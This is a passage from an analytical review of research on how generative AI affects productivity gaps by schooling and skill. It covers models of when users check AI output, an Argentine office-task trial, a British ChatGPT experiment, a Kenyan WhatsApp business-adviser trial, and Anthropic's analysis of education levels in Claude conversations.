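Huang and colleagues treat ability as fixed, but in the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026), skill rises with effort and decays over time. The AI either works or fails, and users judge which has happened before they decide how hard to work. Users with no skill at the task judge no better than chance, and accuracy improves with skill.

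In the model's simplest case, a task is complete when skill, AI help and effort add up to 1. The AI supplies everything when it works and nothing when it fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI works 80% of the time and that effort is worthwhile only if the chance it will be needed is above 50%. A user who can't tell whether the AI has failed sees only a 20% chance that her effort will be needed, so she makes none. A more skilled user who can tell works only after a failure, and then makes up whatever is missing. She therefore makes more effort on average, although she needs less of it to finish a task, and this extra effort keeps her skilled.

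To see what this does to a population, suppose there are three skill levels, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. People move up a level at a rate that depends on their effort and slip down at a constant rate. In the long run, the ratio of people at one level to people at the level below equals the rate of moving up divided by the rate of slipping down. Let this ratio be 0.5 for people who make no effort. For people who make up for the AI's failures, let it be 2.5 at the lowest level and 2 at the middle one, where there is less to make up for.

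| Who can tell when the AI has failed | Low skill | Middle skill | High skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| Everybody | 12% | 29% | 59% |
| Only people with middle or high skill | 40% | 20% | 40% |

When verification ability rises with skill, the population can split into a skilled group that keeps practising and an unskilled group that doesn't. Aouad and colleagues prove that this split never occurs in the model when everyone has the same verification ability, whatever the rates are. The skill distribution then has a single peak, which may be at the top or the bottom of the skill range.

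The proof shows only that some combination of skill levels and rates will split the population, provided the AI is capable enough and some further conditions hold. It doesn't show that real rates have this effect. The unskilled group also doesn't do badly in the short run. In the example, they complete 84% of the work on average, because the AI usually does it.

The model assumes that people use the same skill to do the task and to judge the AI, which matters for the question of education. This assumption describes domain expertise, such as the bookkeeper's knowledge of tax, better than it describes schooling.

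### Does judgement always help?

Economists often say that AI makes human judgement more valuable. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) make this claim precise by dividing a worker's contribution into three parts. *Implementation skill* is the ability to carry out a task. *Opportunity judgement* is the ability to see what could be started or improved. *Payoff judgement* is knowing what to do with a result, such as which treatment to give after a diagnosis.

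AI replaces implementation skill, so it helps people with little of that skill most. AI always complements opportunity judgement, the ability to see what could be improved. Suppose a writer improves a draft until she can't see anything else to improve. If she has a 50% chance of seeing each next improvement, she makes one on average. If she has an 80% chance, she makes four, so a tool that makes every improvement easier is worth four times as much to her.

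Payoff judgement complements AI only if the result is more likely to be right with the tool than without it. It may not be, because people put in less effort when they have the tool, and this can reduce accuracy more than the tool improves it. The same trade-off applies to Carl, who delegates without checking.

Neither opportunity judgement nor payoff judgement is quite the ability to catch errors. Opportunity judgement is closer to stating a task well. In writing, payoff judgement includes recognising whether a text does its job, which is close to checking it. In the medical example, however, a doctor with good payoff judgement knows the treatment for the diagnosed condition and gives it even when the diagnosis is wrong. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. So even if educated people have better judgement and gain more from AI, they may not be better at noticing its mistakes.

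### Why a narrowing gap may widen again

Agrawal and colleagues also predict that wage inequality can fall and then rise as AI improves. At first AI makes up for differences in implementation skill, and later it magnifies differences in opportunity judgement. The initial fall happens only if people differ enough in implementation skill to begin with. If they differed only in judgement, inequality would rise from the start.

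Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, get a similar reversal without giving judgement a special role. In their model a job consists of several tasks, and workers hand a task to the AI only if the AI is better at it than they are. Suppose the tasks are drafting and checking, and output is the square root of the product of the worker's two skill levels. A strong worker with a skill of 4 in drafting and 9 in checking produces 6. A weak worker with skills of 1 and 4 produces 2.

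An AI that drafts at level 4 raises the weak worker's output to 4 and doesn't change the strong worker's, so the gap falls from 4 to 2. If the AI reaches level 25, both workers use it, and the strong worker produces 15 while the weak one produces 10. The gap grows to 5, larger than before AI, because the strong worker applies better checking to much better drafts.

The reversal depends on the same person being better at both tasks. If one worker drafts better and the other checks better, an AI can widen the gap immediately by helping the more productive worker with her weaker task. Benzell and Myers report that mathematical and verbal test scores correlate at 0.61 among employed Americans, so in the general population it seems more likely that the same person is better at both, at least for cognitive work. This may not hold inside a single firm, because firms tend to hire people of similar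 overall ability, so a colleague who is worse at one task is probably better at another.

An experiment in which AI narrows the gap between more and less educated people is therefore weak evidence that a better AI would do the same. The gap could widen again once the AI surpasses everyone at its part of the job, if more educated people are better at the rest.

Nobody in this model can rely on the AI too much, because workers always know whether it is better than they are. Benzell and Myers concede in a footnote that some experiments contradict this. In these experiments, which include a trial with Kenyan business owners, some participants did worse with AI than without it. Benzell and Myers take this as a sign of mistaken beliefs, but Dana and Carl show that people with correct beliefs may also accept worse results to save effort.

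### What users would have to know

To make their calculations, Dana and Carl must know how accurate the AI is, how good they are at checking, and how much an error will harm them. Huang and colleagues allow users to be wrong about the AI's accuracy. Near the break-even point, a small misjudgement of the AI does as much damage as a lack of checking ability. If Dana believes the AI is right 70% of the time when it is actually right 65% of the time, her checking effort falls from 0.31 to 0.10, and she catches 4% of its errors instead of 11%.

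The model doesn't include users who misjudge their own skill, but its equations can be used to work out what would happen. If Carl thought he was as good a checker as Dana, he would check as much as she does and catch some errors, so overconfidence would improve his work. At higher skill levels the effect reverses. The optimal checking effort peaks at an α of about 0.63 and then declines, because very good checkers find what they need quickly. Someone who wrongly believed he was one of them could stop too early.

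The assumption that errors have consequences for the user probably matters more. If being right were worth 2 points to Dana instead of 14, catching an error would gain her nothing once the effort of redoing the question was subtracted, so she wouldn't check even if she were the best checker in the firm. Many chatbot users are in roughly this position. The illustrator faces no penalty for a false deduction if nobody examines her return, and a student may never learn that an essay contained an invented fact. A course in checking might change very little for such users, because they have no reason to use the ability they already have.

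In the model, checking also never leads anyone to reject a right answer, so more checking always means more right answers. Real users can check a right answer and still reject it.

### Where schooling would fit

None of these four models measures schooling. Huang and colleagues use verification reliability, Aouad and colleagues use skill at the task, Agrawal and colleagues use judgement, and Benzell and Myers use skill levels for each task. Researchers would need data to show that any of these abilities is linked to schooling.

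Schooling could have opposing effects. It might raise α by making people better at reading sources, but it might also raise β, so that they do more by hand and have less AI output to check. Educated people also tend to earn more, so they give up more income for each hour they spend checking, which in the model is a reason to check less. The model assumes that every worker chooses the best possible amount of checking, so it excludes the allocative effect, the idea that schooling makes people better at choosing. It therefore can't show whether less educated users check the wrong answers, or check too little given their own abilities.

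Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the model's quantities from data, using one clinician who read 38 X-ray cases. The clinician was right in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, and the AI was right in 36.8%. From these rates and the time spent, they infer that the clinician checked with 90% of the maximum effort but caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. Under the model, this clinician should have ignored the AI. Before making these estimates, they dropped the 4.9% of cases in which the clinician seemed to have overruled a correct AI.

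To study the role of schooling, researchers would need the same measurements for many people with different amounts of it, along with tests of their subject knowledge and AI literacy. They would also have to separate ability from effort. Carl catches no errors when he decides for himself how much to check, so a researcher who saw only that would conclude that he can't check. Giving everyone the same time to check a set of answers, some of them wrong, would show that he is nearly as good as Dana. Researchers could then let people choose how long to check and randomly vary how much they earn for being right. This would show whether people with more schooling also put more effort into checking when it earns them more.

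## An Argentine trial of adults with more and less schooling

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave people with more and less schooling the same office task and let about half of them, chosen at random, use an AI assistant. Most earlier experiments had compared people within one firm or occupation, such as consultants or customer-support agents, whose schooling tends to be similar. The gap in work quality between people with more and less schooling was three-quarters smaller among those who could use the assistant. But the trial didn't record how often the assistant was wrong or who noticed.

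### Who took part

The trial ran online in Argentina from September to November 2025, and 1,174 people aged 25 to 45 finished it. The less educated group (520 people) had a high school diploma and had completed less than half of a further degree, if any. The more educated group (654 people) had completed more than half of a degree at a university or technical institute, and 71% of them had finished one.

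The trial drew the line between more and less schooling halfway through a degree. This is unusual but makes sense in Argentina, where public higher education is free and has open admission, so many people enrol and complete only a little of it. Cruces and colleagues fixed this definition before the trial, and the results hold when they draw the line elsewhere or leave out everyone with an unfinished degree.

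Everyone in the trial had a school diploma, so the trial can't show how people with very little schooling would do. The researchers also couldn't assign schooling at random. The more educated participants were more likely to have a job (89% against 78%) and to have used AI before (77% against 68%), and the two groups may also have differed in general cognitive ability, which the trial didn't test.

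### An email about slow burgers

In one version of the task, the participant helps to manage a burger delivery business with two branches. The boss writes that customers of the North branch are complaining about delays. He asks whether the delivery platform is to blame, whether North has more orders than South, whether anything else in an attached report is relevant, and what to do about it. The report includes a graph of daily orders and these figures:

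| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Time to accept an order | 10 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Time to prepare it | 29 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Time to deliver it | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Grill staff | 2 | 2 |
| Their average time in the job | 0.5 months | 4 months |
| All staff | 12 | 12 |
| Their average time in the job | 11.6 months | 6 months |

An order takes 54 minutes at North and 40 at South, and 11 of the 14 extra minutes are spent in the kitchen. Both branches have two people on the grill, but North's have been there for only two weeks on average. A participant who looked only at the averages for all staff would think North had the more experienced team.

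The other two versions have the same structure. In one, a shop advertises heaters in summer and fans at the start of winter. In the other, an office cafeteria sells fewer lunches at a site where most staff can work from home on Fridays. None of the tasks requires specialist knowledge, so the trial separates schooling from domain expertise better than studies of doctors can.

The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model well behind the best ones now available, and appeared in a chat window beside the task. The researchers had loaded the report into it but left out the boss's email, so participants had to do the first part of oversight themselves by explaining what the boss wanted to know. A short tutorial taught them this with a map of South America. If they typed "Solve the task", the assistant described the map, because it hadn't been given the question. Participants could check the assistant's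 answers only against the report, since the rules barred outside sources.

Participants had much more to gain from a good answer than most chatbot users do. The best answers earned 25,000 pesos (about $18) in supermarket vouchers, more than 15 hours' pay at the minimum wage, for roughly 20 minutes' work. The researchers ranked people against others with the same level of education and the same access to AI, then paid the top third in full, the middle third half, and the bottom third nothing.

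Content counted for two-thirds of the grade and writing for one-third. A proposed solution earned no points unless it addressed the root cause of the problem. Another AI model, GPT-5-mini, graded every answer ten times, and the researchers averaged the results. An AI grader might favour text written by an AI, so two economics students also graded 117 answers without knowing who had used the assistant. Their average grades correlated with the AI's at 0.95.

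### Three-quarters of the gap

The scores in the table are in standard deviations (SD), with the average of the less educated group without AI set to zero.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Score with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Found the root cause without AI | 49.5% | 64.7% | 15.2 points |
| Found the root cause with AI | 84.1% | 88.1% | 4.0 points |
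| Minutes taken without AI | 10.7 | 10.4 | 0.3 |
| Minutes taken with AI | 9.7 | 8.9 | 0.8 |

The assistant raised the scores of less educated people by 1.242 SD and those of more educated people by 0.834 SD. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. The gap narrowed in both content and writing, so the assistant did more than improve people's prose.

The gap clearly narrowed, but the size of the reduction is less certain. The remaining gap of 0.139 SD could be due to chance, and its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.31 SD, which would be more than half of the original gap.

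These averages include everyone who had access to the assistant, including the 19% of less educated and 14% of more educated people who never used it. This difference in use may explain much of the remaining gap. If those who never used the assistant found the root cause as often as people in their education group who didn't have it, then those who did use it found the root cause about 92% of the time in both groups.

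A similar calculation works for the overall score. Access to the assistant raised the share of less educated people using AI by 70 percentage points (some people without access seem to have cheated). Since access raised their average score by 1.242 SD, each additional user gained about 1.8 SD on average. If the less educated had used the assistant as often as the more educated, and the extra users had gained as much as the others, the remaining gap between the groups would have been about 0.06 SD.

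### When the boss asks in person

After the task, everyone answered some questions without AI. In the first, the boss in the story has been ill and hasn't read the email, and he asks the participant to briefly explain the cause of the problem before he goes into a meeting. Two multiple-choice questions followed, one about the graph and one about a fact in the report, such as whether the two branches had the same number of grill staff.

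On average, people who had used the assistant were no worse at explaining their answers, even though those answers may not really have been their own. On the questions that asked for explanations, the less educated scored 0.171 SD higher with the assistant than without it, and the more educated scored about the same either way. The more educated still scored 0.200 SD higher than the less educated among those who had had the assistant, compared with 0.300 SD among those who hadn't, but the difference between these two gaps could easily be due to chance.

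The whole improvement came from the question about the cause, which people could answer by remembering the assistant's output. On the multiple-choice questions, the assistant made no detectable difference to either group, and the gap between the groups was 0.21 SD with or without it.

Cruces and colleagues then divided the people with access to the assistant by how much of the task they asked it about and how long they spent. The scale is the same as before.

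| Help from the assistant | Time spent | Task score | Score on later questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | More | 1.88 | 0.73 |
| More | Less | 1.97 | 0.07 |
| Less | More | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Less | Less | 0.55 | −0.15 |

The people in the first two rows did equally good work, so a boss who saw only the emails couldn't have told the two groups apart. But those who had worked quickly could explain much less of their work afterwards.

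About 24% of the more educated and 21% of the less educated got a lot of help and finished quickly, so more schooling didn't make people less likely to delegate in this way. Among these people, the more educated were only about 0.08 SD ahead on the later questions. Among people who got a lot of help and took their time, the more educated were ahead by about 0.39 SD. This fits the model in which skill at checking makes no difference unless a person makes the effort to check.

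This evidence is weak, though. Each group has only about 50 to 90 people, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. People also chose how long to spend, and someone who takes longer may be more interested in the task or simply slower. The overall pattern in the table stayed much the same when the researchers adjusted for education, age, gender, employment and work experience, but this doesn't rule out differences in motivation.

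### What people typed and what they pasted

The researchers also had a language model classify the conversations of the 471 people who used the assistant. The two groups relied on the assistant about equally. The less educated sent 2.8 messages on average and the more educated sent 3.0, and both groups asked for help with about 61% of the task. The share of the task that people asked about accounts for 42% of the variation in their scores, and adding all the other measures from the conversations raises this only to 49%. The gap probably narrowed so much because the less educated asked for as much help as the more educated, and the help was good.

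The more educated participants gave somewhat better instructions. They scored 0.174 SD higher on an index of how well people guided the assistant's reasoning, though the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Participants scored higher on this index if they asked the assistant to justify its claims with data or cross-check sources, or if they pasted in the boss's email. The more educated were also more likely to develop the request over several substantial messages (22% against 14%). More of them began with a specific first message (36% against 29%), but that difference could be due to chance.

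The size of these differences depends on how the researchers define them. A March 2026 version of the paper had the same main results, but in it Cruces and colleagues used separate indices for asking the assistant to reason carefully and for giving it context. The more educated were 0.183 SD ahead on the first and only 0.033 SD ahead on the second. They were also 0.145 SD ahead in giving instructions about the content of the draft. The May 2026 version combines these with instructions about style, and the lead falls to 0.066 SD. Neither the 0.145 SD lead nor the 0.066 SD lead is statistically significant.

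The two groups differed most clearly in what they submitted. Among the less educated, 70% sent the boss an email written entirely by the assistant, compared with 60% of the more educated. The more educated more often mixed the assistant's text with their own or paraphrased it.

The tutorial had told everyone that they could copy freely, so the copying isn't clear evidence of failed oversight. Copying also seems to have worked, since people who pasted everything scored about 0.11 SD higher than those who pasted only part of it, and about 0.75 SD higher than those who paraphrased. Cruces and colleagues suggest that the more educated kept some of their lead because what they added to the assistant's text was better. That is possible, but people who added something of their own didn't score higher on average than people who added nothing. The conversations also don't show whether someone who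 pasted a whole draft had read it closely and found nothing wrong, or had never read it.

All of these are associations, because nobody was assigned to write detailed instructions or to copy. Conscientious people might write longer instructions and also do better work for other reasons. Even if the instructions did cause the higher scores, they wouldn't explain much. People one SD higher on the index of guiding the assistant's reasoning scored 0.25 SD higher on the task, so a lead of 0.174 SD on the index would raise task scores by about 0.04 SD.

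### A British experiment without the narrowing

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, found that AI helped people with and without degrees about equally. In July 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, they gave 1,041 British adults three tasks, encouraging about half to use ChatGPT and telling the rest not to. Participants improved a rude and badly spelled email, judged how persuasive two essays on universal basic income were, and answered questions about a difficult passage from a law school admission test.

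On a five-point scale, ChatGPT raised scores by 0.84 points on the email, 0.43 on the essays and 1.35 on the passage. Graduates gained slightly more than non-graduates on all three tasks, but chance could easily explain these differences.

One possible reason is that graduates and non-graduates differed little without AI. Cruces and colleagues, referring to a 2025 version of the study, say that schooling made no difference to performance without AI. In the 2023 draft, however, graduates without ChatGPT scored 0.16 to 0.26 points higher than non-graduates on all three tasks, though only the difference on the passage was statistically significant, and only at the 10% level. When Haslberger and colleagues applied survey weights, that difference rose to 0.41 points and was clearly significant. Without the weights, the gaps were roughly 0.15 to 0.26 SD, less than half the gap in Argentina.

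The sample may also have hidden an effect of schooling. Everyone in it already had a ChatGPT account, when only 16% of the people the survey company asked had one. A non-graduate who had opened an account by the spring of 2023 was probably more interested in technology than most. About 79% of the sample were graduates, and with only about 210 non-graduates, the estimates are also imprecise. They don't rule out that ChatGPT closed the whole gap on the passage.

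The Argentine researchers designed and piloted their tasks to be challenging for less educated people, so the 0.548 SD they found doesn't show how much schooling matters in office work generally. They also built the assistant into the page, loaded the report and taught people how to use the assistant. In Britain, participants had to open ChatGPT themselves and give it the text, and about 70% were on a mobile device.

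The British experiment didn't measure whether people caught errors either. But in the group encouraged to use ChatGPT, people who spent longer on a task tended to score lower, and this pattern began at shorter times than in the group without it. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that some people may have made ChatGPT's answers worse by trying to improve them. If so, their mistake was relying on ChatGPT too little. But the slower people may instead have been unfamiliar with ChatGPT, or may not have used it at all.

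### Was the assistant ever wrong?

Nobody counted the Argentine assistant's mistakes, but it was probably right about the root cause most of the time. If it had often been wrong, people who asked for a lot of help and finished quickly should have done worse than those who took longer, but they didn't. If about 92% of users found the root cause, fewer than 40 people across both groups missed it, and some of them may never have asked the assistant about it.

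Smaller faults were more common. Among people with access to the assistant, only 13% of the less educated and 21% of the more educated got a nearly perfect score. But the scores don't show whether the assistant left a point out because it misread the report or because the user never passed on that part of the boss's email.

When an assistant is usually right, even a large difference in how well people catch its errors makes only a small difference to their results. Suppose the assistant names the wrong cause 10% of the time, and that less educated users catch a fifth of these errors while more educated users catch two-fifths. The less educated would then be right 92% of the time and the more educated 94%. That two-point difference is well within the trial's margin of error for the gap in finding the root cause, which was more than five points either way.

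The trial also can't be used to calculate the usual scores for reliance on AI, because it didn't record what participants thought before they consulted the assistant. Few of them seem to have worked out an answer and then compared it with the AI's. According to the March version, both groups asked the assistant to check their own answer on only 2.6% of the parts of the task.

The multiple-choice questions come closest to testing what an overseer would need. If the assistant had blamed the delays on a shortage of grill staff, a participant who remembered that both branches had two would have had good reason to object. More educated participants remembered such facts better, and the assistant didn't narrow this gap, although it did narrow the gap in the emails. So the more educated might have caught more errors if there had been more to catch. But the trial didn't test whether participants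 would use a fact they remembered to challenge a confident answer.

A small change to the design could test this. For some participants, the assistant could wrongly blame the delivery platform. The report shows that delivery took only two minutes longer at North, so anyone who checked it could catch the error. The researchers could then count how many people in each group did.

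## Kenyan business owners with an AI adviser

People in the Argentine trial lost little by copying the assistant, because it was usually right. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested AI advice where following a bad suggestion costs money. They gave about half of 640 small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser and tracked everyone's sales and profits. On average the adviser made no detectable difference. But businesses that were doing well before the experiment seem to have gained about 15%, while those that were doing badly lost 8–10%.

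### Advice over WhatsApp

The researchers used Facebook advertisements in 2023 to recruit the owners, who ran farms, food stalls, clothes shops and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 near the bottom of the sample to about $340 near the top.

The adviser ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from March 2023, and owners used it through the messaging app WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a number to learn more about one. The researchers had instructed it to avoid costly or high-tech ideas. It had no information about a business beyond what the owner typed, so a short introduction taught owners to describe their situation. For example, a sugarcane farmer should mention his two acres and the drought instead of just asking how to make more money. The introduction also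 warned that the advice could be wrong and encouraged owners to think carefully about which suggestions to follow.

The other owners received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Earlier studies had found that people rarely use such guides, and only one owner mentioned them afterwards. The guides served as a placebo. Both groups had received something that was supposed to help, so they had similar reasons to report good results.

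Owners answered three surveys before the experiment and four in the two months after it began. Each survey asked for sales and profits over the past week and the past month, and the researchers combined these four figures into one index. They had planned in advance to compare businesses that scored above the median on this index before the experiment (here called strong) with those that scored below it (weak).

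### Losses for weak businesses

The table gives the working paper's main estimates, in standard deviations of the index.

| | Effect of the adviser | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All businesses | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Weak businesses | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Strong businesses | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Difference between strong and weak | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

The loss is better established than the gain, which could be due to chance. Sales and profits vary much more among strong businesses, so the estimate of their gain is less precise. When Otis and colleagues correct for the number of comparisons they made, in the appendix to the published article, the loss and the difference between the groups remain significant at the 5% level, but the gain does not.

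The difference also shrank between versions. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a later preprint, put it at nearly 0.25 SD. The final article in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts it at "over 0.20" SD. The working paper reported a loss of about 8% and a gain of just over 15%. The final article reports a loss of nearly 10% and says strong businesses "may have" gained over 15%.

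The 8% figure probably understates the weak businesses' loss as a share of their own earnings. In the working paper's appendix, a tenth of a standard deviation comes to about 8.6% for both groups, although the weak businesses earned much less to begin with.

However, the result is less secure on a scale that emphasises proportional changes, where the difference between strong and weak businesses is about 0.14 SD and could easily be due to chance. Otis and colleagues reject this scale because the few owners who reported no sales or profits distort it. Their objection is reasonable, but the result depends partly on measuring changes in shillings rather than percentages.

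If the weak owners really did lose money, they probably misjudged the advice. The loss is hard to explain as a sensible decision to give up some accuracy to save effort, because putting advice into practice usually takes effort. The Kenyan owners also worked for themselves, and in the model of the two tax preparers, a self-employed person who judges the odds correctly can't be worse off by her own standards for having an AI.

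### Similar advice, different changes

The researchers looked for the point where weak and strong owners diverged, using all the owners' messages, the adviser's replies, and the owners' own descriptions of what they had changed in their businesses.

Weak and strong owners asked the adviser for help about equally often. About 90% of weak owners and 86% of strong ones asked it something, and among those who did, the median number of messages was nine for weak owners and eight for strong ones. Both groups asked about similar topics, such as farming, finding customers and starting new lines of business, and both received a median of 15 suggestions. When the researchers trained a program to tell weak owners from strong ones by their questions or by the replies, it did no better than guessing.

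Both groups also seem to have acted on the advice. Owners were more likely to use a word when describing changes to their business if it had appeared in the replies they received, even after the researchers accounted for the words in the owners' questions.

The groups diverged in what they changed. The researchers searched the descriptions for words about discounts, special offers and advertising.

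| | Without the adviser | With the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Weak businesses | 41% | 53% |
| Strong businesses | 55% | 50% |

The rise among weak businesses is statistically significant, but the fall among strong ones is not. Strong owners with the adviser used about 20% more unusual words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which suggests they made changes specific to their business. About one in ten of them mentioned the AI without being asked, compared with about one in forty weak owners who had it. One had learned about other ways to get power during blackouts, and another had started renting out gaming accessories in his internet café.

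Otis and colleagues conclude that weak owners were more likely to pick generic suggestions that didn't suit their business, while strong owners found the useful ones. They print two full conversations that show how this could happen.

A milk seller with a weak business had raised prices because the supplier had raised theirs, and some customers had left. The adviser suggested explaining the increase, offering small freebies, and pricing more flexibly. The seller typed "5" to learn more about pricing, and the adviser's next list of suggestions included a free litre for anyone who bought ten and "buy one get one free".

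Suppose the seller buys milk at 55 shillings a litre and sells it at 65 (these prices are invented). The profit on ten litres is 100 shillings. Giving away an eleventh litre costs the seller 55, which cuts the profit to 45, and the seller would have to sell more than twice as much milk to earn the same 100. "Buy one get one free" would lose money on every sale. The adviser suggested these discounts without asking how much the seller earned on each litre.

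The seller later asked what else to stock and chose other dairy products from the list. Customers didn't like them, and the seller told the adviser that yogurt hadn't worked. The adviser then suggested making cheese, which the seller had already said customers didn't like, and running workshops on dairy foods such as homemade yogurt.

The other conversation is with the owner of a fast-food stall near a minibus terminus, whose business was strong. The adviser suggested unusual dishes, a loyalty scheme and sponsoring community events. The owner objected that unusual dishes would cost more to make and low- and middle-income customers might not pay for them. When the adviser recommended collecting customer feedback, the owner pointed out that many customers were passengers passing through, whose opinions might not be reliable. The advice was about as generic as the milk seller's, but the stall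 owner checked it against what they knew about their customers.

The researchers chose these examples, though, and the conversations don't show whether the milk seller gave any milk away or whether either business did better afterwards.

The word search is also a rough measure of bad advice. It counted every description containing "offer" or "reduc", so an owner who began "offering after sales service" counted as someone who gave discounts or advertised. Among owners without the adviser, strong ones were more likely than weak ones to mention such things, so discounts and advertising can't be bad for every business. In the working paper, Otis and colleagues don't measure the link between these changes and the losses. They reason that price cuts and advertising lower profits if they don't bring in enough extra sales.

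The experiment is fairly good evidence that access to the adviser made weak owners worse off. Since access was random, some of these owners must have done something harmful as a result, despite the warning to choose carefully, though nobody knows exactly what they did. The experiment can't show whether the warning helped, because everyone with the adviser received it.

### The first explanation

In the February 2024 version, Otis and colleagues instead thought weak owners had suffered these losses because they asked about harder problems. One owner, for example, wrote that low demand had left a shop bankrupt, while another asked how best to spend 20,000 shillings on expanding.

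To measure difficulty, the researchers compared the text of each question with two sample questions, one from a business in deep trouble and one from a business with few problems. Weak owners' questions were 0.22 SD closer to the troubled business's question, but the confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.47. The difference was barely significant when they analysed messages instead of owners. They also found no clear differences in the number, length or quality of questions, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

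A later version of the working paper, still dated 2024, replaced this explanation with the one about choosing advice. The final article, whose appendix cites work from 2025, keeps the new explanation but says only that the difference "does not appear to" come from the questions or the advice. By April 2026 the wording was less cautious. The summary of *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), an article for managers by the same researchers, says that weaker owners "lacked the judgment to filter it out".

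The later analysis doesn't rule out the earlier one. Even a program that made perfect use of a 0.22 SD difference would sort only about 54% of owners correctly. The program that classified owners as weak or strong from their questions was right 49% of the time, with a confidence interval from 42% to 57%, so it could easily have missed a difference of that size. The researchers proposed both explanations after seeing the results, and the evidence for each is modest.

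I find the newer explanation more plausible, mainly because hard questions alone can't explain the losses. Weak owners without the adviser presumably had equally hard problems. A useless answer to a hard question does little damage unless the owner acts on it, so even if the first explanation is right, weak owners must have followed suggestions they should have rejected.

But judgement may not be the only cause. Strong businesses may have had more money to carry out a good idea, or enough customers for a loyalty scheme to pay off. The same suggestion could help one business and hurt another, even if both owners understood it equally well. Otis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether weak owners could be helped to choose better, or whether the losses reflect deeper differences in skill.

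### Is this about schooling?

The experiment divided owners by past sales and profits, which depend on skill but also on money, location and luck. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that "you need expertise as a complement to AI access". The fast-food owner's knowledge of the customers is a good example. It is domain expertise, which an owner may have gained without much schooling. But nobody tested the owners' expertise directly.

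The researchers recorded education but didn't report the adviser's effects separately by education level. Of the 640 owners, 53% had completed college, 37% had started but not finished it, and 10% had never started. The researchers planned to compare owners only by past performance, gender and earlier use of ChatGPT. They used education as a statistical control, and as one of many inputs to a machine-learning method that predicted who would gain from the adviser. The share of strong businesses was 23 percentage points higher among the owners with the highest predicted gains, but the published results of this analysis don't show whether the share of graduates was also higher.

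About 64 owners had never started college. Even if all of them were among the 320 owners in the weak half, which lost money, four-fifths of that half had at least started college. Their education didn't protect the group as a whole, though graduates in it may have lost less or more than the others.

Familiarity with chatbots didn't detectably help either. The 36% of owners who already used ChatGPT at least once a week gained about as much from the adviser as everyone else. But the margin of error was around a quarter of a standard deviation either way, so the study could have missed a fairly large benefit.

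### Open-ended advice and self-contained tasks

AI narrowed the gap between people with more and less schooling in Argentina, but widened the gap between strong and weak businesses in Kenya. Otis and colleagues think their result differs from those of earlier experiments because they studied a different kind of task. Most earlier experiments gave everyone a fixed task for which the AI's output was either mostly useful or mostly harmful. Kenyan business owners who used the adviser each received a couple of dozen suggestions of mixed value and had to choose among them.

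Suppose an owner receives 24 suggestions. Eight would each raise profits by 5%, eight would do nothing, and eight would each lower profits by 5% (again, the numbers are invented). An owner who tries three at random can expect no change on average. One who recognises the good suggestions and tries three of them gains 15%, while one who is drawn to the bad ones loses 15%. If all 24 were good, anyone who tried three would gain 15%, however skilled they were at choosing.

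Stronger users also gained more in Roldán's experiment at a university debating competition, and in Anand and Idan's study of people teaching themselves a technical subject. The assistant's text could be the finished product in Argentina, but in these two activities, as in Kenya, the user has to do more with it. A debater has to choose arguments that will hold up against an opponent's reply and defend them aloud. Someone learning a subject has to understand the explanation and work out what to ask next.

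The Argentine task was also self-contained, because the assistant already had the report and needed little more than the boss's questions. The AI adviser in Kenya could learn about a business only from its owner, so the owner had to know which facts mattered.

This contrast is suggestive, but no experiment has tested it by giving the same people both kinds of task. The Argentine study grouped people by schooling and the Kenyan study grouped them by business performance, so the results might have differed even if the tasks had been the same.

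People can also gain more from AI without catching more of its errors. A good debater might gain more because she delivers the AI's arguments better, and a strong business might gain more because it can afford to try the AI's suggestions. The losses among weak businesses are better evidence of poor oversight, since an owner who ignored the adviser would have lost almost nothing. A newer model would probably make fewer bad suggestions than GPT-4 did in 2023, but it still wouldn't have the milk seller's profit margin unless the seller supplied it, either unprompted or in reply to a question.

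## What a million Claude conversations show

Anthropic, which makes Claude, can study far more people than the trials in Argentina and Kenya did because it has users' conversations with Claude. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) found that the years of education needed to understand people's prompts closely matched the years needed to understand Claude's responses. It took this as a signal that "countries with higher educational attainment may be better positioned to benefit from AI".

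But the data don't include users' actual schooling, so the match is only weak evidence that educated users get better answers. It isn't evidence that they catch more errors.

### How Claude estimates years of schooling

The report covers a million conversations from one week in November 2025 on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service. To protect users' privacy, Claude rather than the researchers reads the conversations. It answers a fixed set of questions about each one, including how many years of education a person would need to understand the user's prompts and how many to understand Claude's responses. Twelve years corresponds to a high school education and 16 to a college degree. Requests for help with software average about 13.8 years on both measures, and requests for help with everyday life average a little over nine.

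Anthropic says the measure is only directionally accurate, so it should rank harder text above easier text even if the number of years is off. The company tested its questions by comparing Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations. It also found that occupations whose tasks involve higher-scoring prompts employ more graduates. That is a reason to trust the measure as a description of the work people bring to Claude, but the same person can bring very different work. A request for a soup recipe would score low even if it came from the historian with a doctorate, and a page of Kant would score high even if a teenager pasted it in.

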